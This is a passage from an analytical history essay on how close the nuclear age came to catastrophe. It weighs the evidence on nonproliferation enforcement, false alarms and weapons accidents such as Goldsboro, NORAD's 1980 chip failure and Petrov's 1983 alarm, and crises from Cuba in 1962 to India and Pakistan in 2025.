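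They also failed against several determined states. Neither superpower stopped China, which the Soviet Union had at first helped, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb after that. Enforcement was unreliable even where Washington had leverage, as it did in Pakistan. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the Americans needed Pakistani help, and Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of their objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that when preventing proliferation conflicted with Cold War strategy, both Washington and Moscow put strategy first. American officials did persuade Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their bombs hidden for years, which was a much smaller achievement than stopping them but may have made it easier for their neighbours to hold back.

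Enforcement could also go badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it was hiding weapons programmes, and found no active nuclear programme. Inspectors had dealt with the nuclear danger before the war, which killed a very large number of Iraqis.

Whether this record counts as a success depends on the comparison. In the roundtable published by Craig and colleagues, the Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer argues that if each new nuclear state is a problem, a rise from five to nine is a failure. Gibbons answers that many people in the 1960s expected far more. Sauer is right that a forecast doesn't prove anything about what would have happened, and forecasters of the period were often wrong. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence than the forecasts, because their governments tried to build the bomb and a stronger state made them stop.

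The larger gap in the argument is that it cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. Great-power enforcement may be the reason there are nine nuclear states and not twenty, but no higher power could enforce restraint on either of these two. Their relationship was decentralized throughout, and they held most of the weapons.

### Few precedents for a world of equals

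If the great-power reading is even partly right, the eighty years show how two roughly equal rivals restrained each other and how strong states restrained weaker ones. They provide much less evidence about a world of many equal powers. For most of the Cold War, one pair of nuclear states mattered far more than the rest, and those two governments could settle a good deal between themselves. Thirty nuclear states would form 435 pairs, compared with 36 among today's nine. If the thirty were of similar strength, none could pressure another into giving up a nuclear weapons program, as Washington did with South Korea.

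Gibbons argues that the treaty system needs a dominant state to run it, though not necessarily the United States. Campbell Craig, who introduced the roundtable, asks what happens if there is none. Some strain is already visible in Russia and China's agreements to supply reactors to countries that refuse the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, which give those countries a choice of patron that Taiwan never had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race would erode the cooperation that nonproliferation has rested on, but argues that all three powers still have an interest in keeping the bomb from others. The leaders who met in Shenzhen may share that view, since they promised a dialogue on proliferation.

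South Asia, where India and Pakistan built their arsenals in defiance of the treaty, comes closest to a test without great-power management. Yet even there, President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to pull his forces back during the Kargil fighting of 1999.

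## How close false alarms and weapons accidents came to war

A stronger ally could press a government to give up nuclear weapons, but it could not prevent a faulty circuit or a bomber breaking up in the air. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear close calls* counts any incident that might have led to at least one nuclear explosion. It therefore lists a bomb falling on a farm alongside a false warning of many incoming missiles, although the two differ greatly in how close they come to causing a war.

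### What still has to go wrong

A bomb can explode by accident without anyone deciding to use it, but only if several safety devices inside it fail together. For the explosion to start a war, the government would also have to blame an enemy and strike back before it found out that the bomb was its own. That is unlikely if the bomb explodes over the country's own farmland on an ordinary day. One bomb in a rural area would also kill far fewer than 10 million people, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe.

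A false alarm leads to a nuclear attack only if operators believe it, officers pass it on, a leader orders a launch within minutes, and crews obey. Any of these people can stop the process. If nobody does, the result is a large attack on a country that can retaliate, which is much worse than one accidental explosion.

Once a commander has decided to fire, most of those chances are gone. When the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo in 1962, only the people around him could still stop a launch. Bennett thinks a false alarm outside a crisis is unlikely to lead to nuclear use, though it can expose a fault that would be far more dangerous during a crisis.

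### The Goldsboro bombs

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the arming rods out of one bomb, just as a deliberate release would have done. The bomb's timer ran, its parachute opened, and the impact set off a firing signal. The bomb did not explode because the crew's cockpit switch for it was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a muddy field. Searchers found its switch in the "arm" position, but a separate high-voltage switch had not closed.

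The best evidence is a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer at the Sandia laboratory, which became public in 2013. Jones concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and he thought it credible that a short circuit could have bypassed the switch as the aircraft broke up. He understood the design and had no obvious reason to embarrass his own laboratory. A defender of the bomb could answer that the switch was there to prevent such a catastrophe and that it worked.

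The margin was still thin by the military's own standard. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1957 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project wanted the chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding accidentally to be below one in 10 million over the bomb's ten-year life. If one bomb in 10,000 went through a crash like Goldsboro, an invented figure, the switch could fail in no more than one such crash in 1,000 to meet that standard. Jones's memo gives little reason to believe it was that reliable.

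American forces have had 36 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons, by Bennett's count. The conventional explosives went off in several, but none of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion. In 1980 an airman servicing a Titan II missile in Arkansas dropped a socket wrench, which fell 70 feet and caused a fuel leak. According to NTI, the missile eventually exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead into a ditch 200 yards away.

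The Goldsboro accident came close to a nuclear detonation but not to war. There was no acute crisis that week, and a surprise attack would have been unlikely to begin with a single bomb on a North Carolina field.

### The exercise that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews also went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After about six minutes, satellites had detected no missiles, and commanders decided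 not to retaliate.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack when the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. This corrects the usual story that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. That is more worrying than a wrong tape, because a rule about tapes would not have prevented it. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

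Witnesses disagree about how seriously people took the warning. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of error almost from the start, but they had reason to say so because Hart was asking why nobody had told the president. Senator Charles Percy, who happened to be at NORAD that day, recalled that "panic broke out". Both accounts could be true of different people in the building.

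### A 46-cent chip

The false alarms of June 1980 are much better documented. NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000, so that they could tell the line was working. A failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. The display then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The fault reached the Pentagon's display twelve minutes after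 the first reading, and at one point that display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

American procedure had three levels of conference call. Officers held the lowest level 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, usually about harmless launches. The second brought in commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the third brought in the president. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference at 2.49, although NORAD had already judged the warning false. Two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. According to a Senate report, the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous and sees no good reason why the alert lasted 33 minutes.

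Three days later the false alarm recurred while NORAD was running the computer in its faulty configuration to find the error. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, confirms this and notes that the alarm stayed below the second level.

The official accounts disagree about times and about who called whom, but they agree that the alarm went no further because the satellites and radars, which did not depend on the faulty chip, showed nothing. These independent sensors were a strong safeguard, and nobody had to break a rule to use them. But Podvig concludes from the same documents that officers who could see the sensor data still gave weight to a display of more or less random numbers, because their checklists covered how to respond to an attack but not what to do about a machine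 they did not trust.

Soviet officers might also have noticed the real activity that an American alert produces, such as aircraft taking off, and American sensors could not remove that danger. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether this could start a chain reaction, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to President Carter about the 1979 alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger".

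The famous story that Carter was one minute from a decision rests on weak evidence, a second-hand account whose year is uncertain. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. Gates had the story from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979. Lewis and colleagues place it in June 1980 when they describe the incident and in 1979 when they draw conclusions from it. June 1980 seems the better fit, since that alarm began at 2.25 a.m. and the chip produced numbers made of 2s and zeros, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to 1979.

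### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) stresses how tense the period was, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe and the NATO exercise Able Archer due that autumn.

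Petrov knew the warning system well enough to doubt it. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and the system could not detect their exhaust trails. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted he had not been certain. The satellite had probably picked up reflected sunlight.

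Nearly everything known about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later. His account is plausible and detailed, but there is no published Soviet log to compare it with.

The claim that Petrov prevented a war also depends on what his superiors would have done. Lewis and colleagues assume that a report of an attack would have started the process of retaliation, with only eight to ten minutes to decide. Some specialists in Soviet forces doubt this. The Soviet Union had organized its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so its leaders had less need to act on a satellite warning alone. They could have waited for ground radars, which would have detected nothing. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher in the chain of command might also have concluded that the alarm was false.

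General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on nuclear command for the Soviet General Staff, said such alarms were frequent. Senior officers who had seen many of them would probably have been slow to believe another. It is reasonable to think that Petrov made a dangerous month safer, but nobody outside Russia can say by how much without knowing his superiors' orders.

### The Norwegian rocket

The false alarm of 25 January 1995 went further up the chain of command. Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than their earlier rockets, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had sent Russia a letter a month earlier giving a range of dates, the launch site and the landing zone, but it seems never to have reached the radar crews. A single missile made little sense as an attack on cities,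 but Russian officers worried that it might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger strike.

President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. He spoke by phone for several minutes with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, until tracking data showed the rocket would land outside Russia.

This is the only one of these false alarms known to have reached a head of state. Even so, several safeguards remained: the radar was working and tracked the rocket until the mistake was obvious, there was only one object, and Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms. Chatham House (2022), a later study from the same institute as Lewis and colleagues, compares the incident with those of 1983, partly to see how much the political climate affected decisions. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase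 for the first time. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command, so he may have exaggerated the drama.

### Okinawa in 1962 and Pakistan in 2022

In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a former American airman's account of an incident that, if true, is more alarming than any of these. John Bordne said that during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the crews of nuclear cruise missiles on Okinawa received a correctly coded order to launch. By his account, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the alert level was one step too low and most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett held off and asked for confirmation, and headquarters told the crews to stand down.

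Other veterans of the missile unit said it never happened. Bassett had died by then, and nobody has produced a document confirming the order. An order that has reached the crews is much closer to war than a false reading on a screen, but one disputed memory is not enough to count the incident as an established near miss.

India's accidental missile launch is well established because India admitted it. On 9 March 2022, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile took off during what the Indian government called routine maintenance and came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It was unarmed and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, and subsequently dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

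The missile was real, so no second sensor could have shown that the warning was false. Pakistani officers had a few minutes to decide what it meant and could not tell whether it carried a warhead. Press reports citing unnamed officials said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. The main safeguards were that there was only one missile, the countries were not fighting, and Pakistan chose to wait. In May 2025, when India was attacking Pakistani air and missile bases, the same error would have looked like another deliberate strike.

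### Two verdicts on the same incidents

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They excluded weapons accidents, so their thirteen cases include neither Goldsboro nor Arkansas. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought each side had escalated knowingly. They did not apply the test very strictly, however. They included Israel in 1973, when Prime Minister Golda Meir refused to prepare a nuclear demonstration, a deliberate and cautious decision. Only four of the thirteen cases, those of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, were false alarms from warning systems.

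*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report, mainly concludes that inadvertent nuclear use is likelier than people had assumed. It also credits prudent individuals, often acting against protocol, with preventing it on several occasions. Petrov fits this description well, but the officers who checked the other sensors during the American alarms fit it badly, because they were following procedure.

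A less famous case on their list is close to a controlled comparison. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had agreed to give a telephone signal if a Soviet attack was imminent. In November 1962, after his arrest, his contacts received the signal. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief in Moscow, guessed that Penkovsky had been caught and, against his instructions, did not tell London. The CIA officer who received the same signal reported it, and his superiors made further checks. The attack warning went no further in either case, which suggests the system could handle this false warning whether or not the officer who received it followed instructions.

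Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed a dozen technical incidents and a larger number of alleged nuclear crises. He judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that with rare exceptions the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful. He therefore rejected the view that luck prevented a catastrophe.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found that the people involved were careful. Tertrais treats that care as normal, while Lewis and colleagues doubt that it will always be there. The evidence on the American false alarms favours Tertrais, because independent sensors contradicted the warnings and no president came near a decision. The evidence for his view is weaker in the Soviet and Russian cases, where his verdict depends on assumptions about what senior officers would have done. "Not-so-close" is a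 poor description of how near a hydrogen bomb came to exploding at Goldsboro.

### Incidents missing from the lists

Any list of incidents depends heavily on which governments release their records. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts ten close calls by country. Six are mainly American, three are mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involves both. None comes from the other seven nuclear states. Bennett notes that the United States has released more documents than any other country, and that most known Soviet cases come from American intelligence and from memoirs. Several of the other seven states have more limited warning systems and less time to decide, so the lack of known incidents there is probably due more to secrecy than to safety.

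American records have gaps too. NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but it kept no record of those events until June 1980. Sagan thought the close calls he found in the archives were probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

The record is also biased in the other direction, because people retell the frightening incidents and forget the ones that operators dismissed at once. On 28 May 1980, six days before the first serious alarm, the same fault made screens at two command centres show thousands of missiles for a few seconds, and nobody called a conference. A complete list would contain many more incidents, but the typical one might look less dangerous.

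Soviet archives would do most to settle how close the false alarms came to war. The General Staff's log for 26 September 1983 could show whether Petrov's superiors had seen the warning anyway, and their standing orders could show whether they would have acted without confirmation from radar. Records of the other false alarms that Yarynich mentioned might be even more useful. If a dozen duty officers had dismissed similar warnings, Petrov's decision was normal practice. If some had passed them on, the records would show how the generals responded.

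Researchers could learn from Pakistan's records what orders followed India's mistaken missile launch in 2022, and from India's whether its crews had made similar mistakes before. Almost nothing is public about how often China's warning system has raised a false alarm. The frequency of false alarms will matter more if, as the US Defense Department believes, China is preparing to adopt a launch-on-warning policy.

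## How close crises between nuclear-armed states came to war

Independent sensors can expose a false alarm, but they cannot stop a leader from escalating a crisis or a local commander from firing a weapon that his government meant to hold back. Nuclear-armed rivals have been through several crises, including border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969. Historians know most about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but some of the most important facts about it took thirty years to come out.

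### What Washington did not know about Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba that could reach much of the United States. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Eight days later President Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade of Cuba. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an all-out invasion. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties if neither side used nuclear weapons.

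The Soviet force of almost 43,000 troops in Cuba had 98 tactical, or battlefield, nuclear warheads, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013): 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American planners assumed that warheads for the long-range missiles had reached the island, but they did not expect to meet nuclear weapons on the beaches. American intelligence never detected any of the tactical warheads. Analysts saw the rocket launchers in photographs but discounted the idea that they had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. History News Network's *The Soviet Plan to Destroy Guantanamo Naval Base* reports that Soviet crews moved cruise missiles with Hiroshima-sized warheads to within 15 miles of the American base on the same day the Joint Chiefs called for an invasion.

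The likelihood that an American invasion of Cuba would have turned nuclear depends on who could order the weapons' use. Crews needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles, but commanders of the tactical weapons could physically fire theirs without them. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had orally authorized them to do so against an American landing. A draft order from September 1962 would have let them fire if they lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. On 27 October Moscow categorically forbade them to use nuclear weapons without its permission.

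The National Security Archive takes this cable as indirect support for Gribkov, since there would have been little need to forbid something that nobody thought was allowed. It concludes that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons at once if the Americans had landed. That seems too confident, because after the cable, firing them would have meant disobeying a direct order. The general in charge of the warheads also later said that "only madmen" would start a war with them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. But an outnumbered force under heavy bombardment, perhaps with no radio link to Moscow, might not have obeyed.

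### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had also sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October, American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Blanton cites a retired American officer who told a 2002 conference that frustrated sailors had packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes, which kept them from exploding until they had sunk to the submarine's depth. Vadim Orlov, who ran radio interception aboard B-59, said it was like sitting in an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. B-59 surfaced among the American ships that night with its batteries exhausted.

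Accounts differ on whether B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, called for the nuclear torpedo before or after the submarine surfaced. Orlov said that Savitsky ordered the crew to ready it while B-59 was still submerged, then calmed down and surfaced. The pacifist newspaper Peace News notes that two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also place the order before the surfacing. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky surfaced to find aircraft firing close by, thought the war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of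 the torpedo.

Arkhipov spoke about it in public only once, in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022) published his talk, in which he described searchlights, low-flying aircraft and more than 300 cannon shells. He said the blinded captain might have dived by instinct and then believed he was at war. He did not mention a nuclear order or his own part in preventing one.

The testimony therefore does not fully support the well-known story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against a launch. Ketov was not aboard, and the officers who were did not witness the exchange on the conning tower. Something alarming probably did happen. The submarine commanders tried for decades to keep the incident quiet, and Arkhipov, who resented its disclosure, had a reason to leave out the worst of it. If Ketov is right, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to correct his captain, which would be luck by Pelopidas's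 definition. A launch would probably have destroyed American ships, and nobody knows how Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear attack at sea.

### A settlement that depended on secrecy

Both leaders were more cautious than their forces. Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, reports that notes of Soviet leadership meetings show Khrushchev pulling back almost immediately after Kennedy's speech of 22 October. On 27 October Kennedy told his advisers that a bloody invasion would look bad if people later learned that a trade could have removed the missiles. That day his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The next morning Khrushchev accepted this secret offer, along with a US promise not to invade Cuba.

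Kennedy had a further concession in reserve. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had a former UN official ready to ask the UN secretary-general, U Thant, to propose the missile trade publicly. Kennedy could then have accepted his own idea as if it came from the United Nations. The evidence is Rusk's memory twenty-five years later, but it fits what Kennedy said on tape.

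The Americans hid the bargain for years because President Kennedy thought the concession too damaging to admit. Robert Kennedy handed back a Soviet letter that mentioned it, saying its publication could do "irreparable harm" to his career. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, denied to Congress that there was a deal. Theodore Sorensen, a Kennedy aide, cut an explicit reference to it from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*. A generation of officials therefore learned that President Kennedy had won by standing firm, without learning that he had also made a concession.

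The warheads stayed in Cuba longer than Washington realized. Khrushchev at first meant to leave the tactical ones there, and on 8 November his envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed gradually handing all the remaining weapons to the Cuban army. Fidel Castro then ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and told his UN representative that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that Castro was too unpredictable to be given them and told him, falsely, that a Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons. The last warheads left on 1 December.

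Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way to avoid war, as Waltz would predict, but on 27 October 1962 neither fully controlled his weapons. That day, American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia.

### Two views of Able Archer

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise took place in November, about six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Some historians believe Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

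The main American evidence on the 1983 war scare is a review completed in 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret files. The board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes its findings. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions against NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It criticized a 1984 intelligence estimate that had dismissed the danger.

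The board praised Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe who saw the Soviet alert and chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces. It called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviets might be.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), argues that this evidence shows what some Americans believed about Soviet fears and not what the Soviets believed. He traces most of the story to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky said that a Soviet programme called RYaN, which collected signs of a coming nuclear attack, had alarmed Moscow about the exercise. Miles found in East German and Czechoslovak archives that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

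Miles also found that East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Soviet general said that his side monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognize a genuine release order. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, held an emergency meeting about the airliner in September, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Also in September, the General Staff had immediately accepted Petrov's report of a false alarm, which would be odd if it had expected an attack.

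Jones and Hoffman (2021), however, reported in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had stood on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. Their source was a 1989 memo by Perroots that became public after Miles's article. The National Security Archive (2025) has since posted a CIA study of Soviet planning in which the analysts admit they did not know how far the war scare "represented a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

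Miles is persuasive about the Soviet political leaders. If they had expected a nuclear attack, their meetings or their allies' files should show some trace of it. His case is weaker for the air force commanders in East Germany and Poland, whose records remain closed. He reads the Soviet alerts as ordinary signalling during a large NATO exercise, but loaded bombs are also consistent with forces preparing to retaliate. The danger was probably that each side would answer the other's alert with a higher one. Perroots asked in his memo what would have happened if he had answered the Soviet alert that way.

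If Miles is right, Able Archer is also poor evidence that deterrence works under pressure, because an exercise the Soviets recognized as routine did little to test the stability of the nuclear balance (Torigian 2021, *Article Review 1024*). Torigian adds that American belief in a near miss mattered whether or not it was true. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. This belief helped lead him to seek steadier relations.

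### Kargil in 1999 and the strikes of May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought each other directly more than any other pair of nuclear states. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. In May India began attacking them with artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered the air force not to cross the line. At least several hundred soldiers died. Lewis and colleagues count the fighting among thirteen cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, and give escalation of the conflict as the cause.

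The evidence of nuclear preparations comes mainly from Washington. Bruce Riedel, a White House official, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible deployment. On 4 July 1999 President Clinton asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whether he knew this, and reminded him of the Cuban missile crisis. By Riedel's account Sharif seemed taken aback and said that India was probably doing the same. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the Pakistani army, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear force was not yet operational, but he had planned the Kargil operation and had reason to play down its risks. If Riedel is right, the elected leader may not have known what his army was doing with its nuclear weapons.

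In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan and on 7 May began four days of strikes, and Pakistan struck back. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) calls this the first large-scale fighting with aircraft, missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states, with the deepest strikes in 50 years. One Indian target was an air base near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. On 10 May Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that no meeting was planned. The announcement may have been a signal meant to bring in the United States. A ceasefire followed the same day.

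No public evidence shows that either side readied a nuclear weapon in 2025. By that measure, Kargil came closer to nuclear war, if Riedel's account is accurate. But the 2025 strikes created a danger that the Kargil fighting did not, because they hit bases with nuclear roles and a Pakistani commander could have mistaken them for an attempt to destroy his country's nuclear weapons.

### The 50% estimate over Ukraine

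In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv and advanced on the Russian-occupied southern city of Kherson. In *The new nuclear terror*, Stallard (2026) writes that American intelligence learned that Vladimir Putin was considering a nuclear strike. The CIA reportedly estimated a 50% chance that he would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if the Russian rout continued. Bunn gives the same figure, but for a Ukrainian offensive that threatened Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014.

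The condition makes a large difference to the overall risk. If there had been, say, a 20% chance that Ukraine would threaten Crimea, a 50% chance of nuclear use in that case would have added 10 percentage points. What happened next also bears differently on the two versions. Russia did lose Kherson that November and did not use a nuclear weapon. But it withdrew across the Dnipro in fairly good order and the front then stabilized, so Ukraine never came close to retaking Crimea.

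American officials warned Russia several times against using nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke publicly of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia. William Burns, the head of the CIA, flew to Ankara to repeat the message to his Russian counterpart. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, called the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, twice. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, Austin told Shoigu that the United States would reconsider all the limits it had placed on its own role in Ukraine. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also publicly opposed nuclear threats that November. Any of these may have influenced Putin, but so may the orderly retreat, which prevented the kind of military disaster that was expected to tempt him to use nuclear weapons. He may also never have come close to giving the order.

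### Are participants' odds worth anything?

According to Sorensen, Kennedy later said that during the Cuban missile crisis the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". His adviser McGeorge Bundy thought the risk had been small. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's view. If the true chance of war was a third, peace had a 67% chance, compared with 99% if the chance of war was 1%, so peace was only about one and a half times as likely on the lower estimate.

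Kennedy's figure is better evidence of what he felt than of the actual risk. He knew how much he was prepared to concede, which Khrushchev did not, and this should have lowered his estimate. Knowing about the tactical warheads and the nuclear torpedoes should have raised it, but he was unaware of both. Nobody can say whether the two effects cancelled out. A president also has some reason to remember a crisis he survived as very dangerous.

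The 2022 estimate of 50% comes from a better source, since analysts with secret intelligence produced it during the crisis to help officials decide what to do. But 50% can also mean that the analysts had no idea. The absence of a nuclear strike does not show that the warning was wrong, because officials acted on it. Biden told Democratic donors that October that this was the first direct nuclear threat since the Cuban crisis, but his remark is weaker evidence because he was speaking to a political audience.

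The figures also describe different events, Kennedy's being for war with the Soviet Union and the CIA's for tactical nuclear use in Ukraine, which might have killed far fewer than 10 million people. Anyone who combines them into one yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe has to estimate separately how likely each event was to escalate that far. The figures are still reason to doubt that the danger in either crisis was negligible, because the people who gave them had better information than almost anyone else.

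### How the crises ended

Fear of escalation probably influenced leaders in all the real crises, but they still needed a way to stop. In Cuba, Kennedy privately offered a concession so that Khrushchev would get something in return for retreating. At Kargil, Clinton gave Sharif little more than a promise to take a personal interest in talks over Kashmir, but that let Sharif withdraw at an American president's request instead of simply losing. In 2025, India and Pakistan both claimed victory. Pakistan thanked Trump for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly.

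Leaders who back down in a crisis can lose power. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly because of Cuba, and Musharraf overthrew Sharif three months after the Washington meeting. Kennedy avoided such punishment by keeping his side of the bargain secret. A leader who expects to be removed for backing down has a reason to keep going, even if he understands what a nuclear war would do.

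Outside mediation has mattered most in South Asia, where both governments wanted good relations with a much stronger United States. No outside power had similar influence over Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The United Nations could have given Kennedy a way to accept a missile trade without appearing to propose it, but it could not have forced him to do so.

Chance played its largest known role at sea in 1962. Its role in the crises of 2022 and 2025 is harder to identify, perhaps only because the records are still secret. In 1963, for example, nobody outside the Soviet navy could have known that the submarine B-59 had been a danger the year before.

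### Did experience make crises safer?

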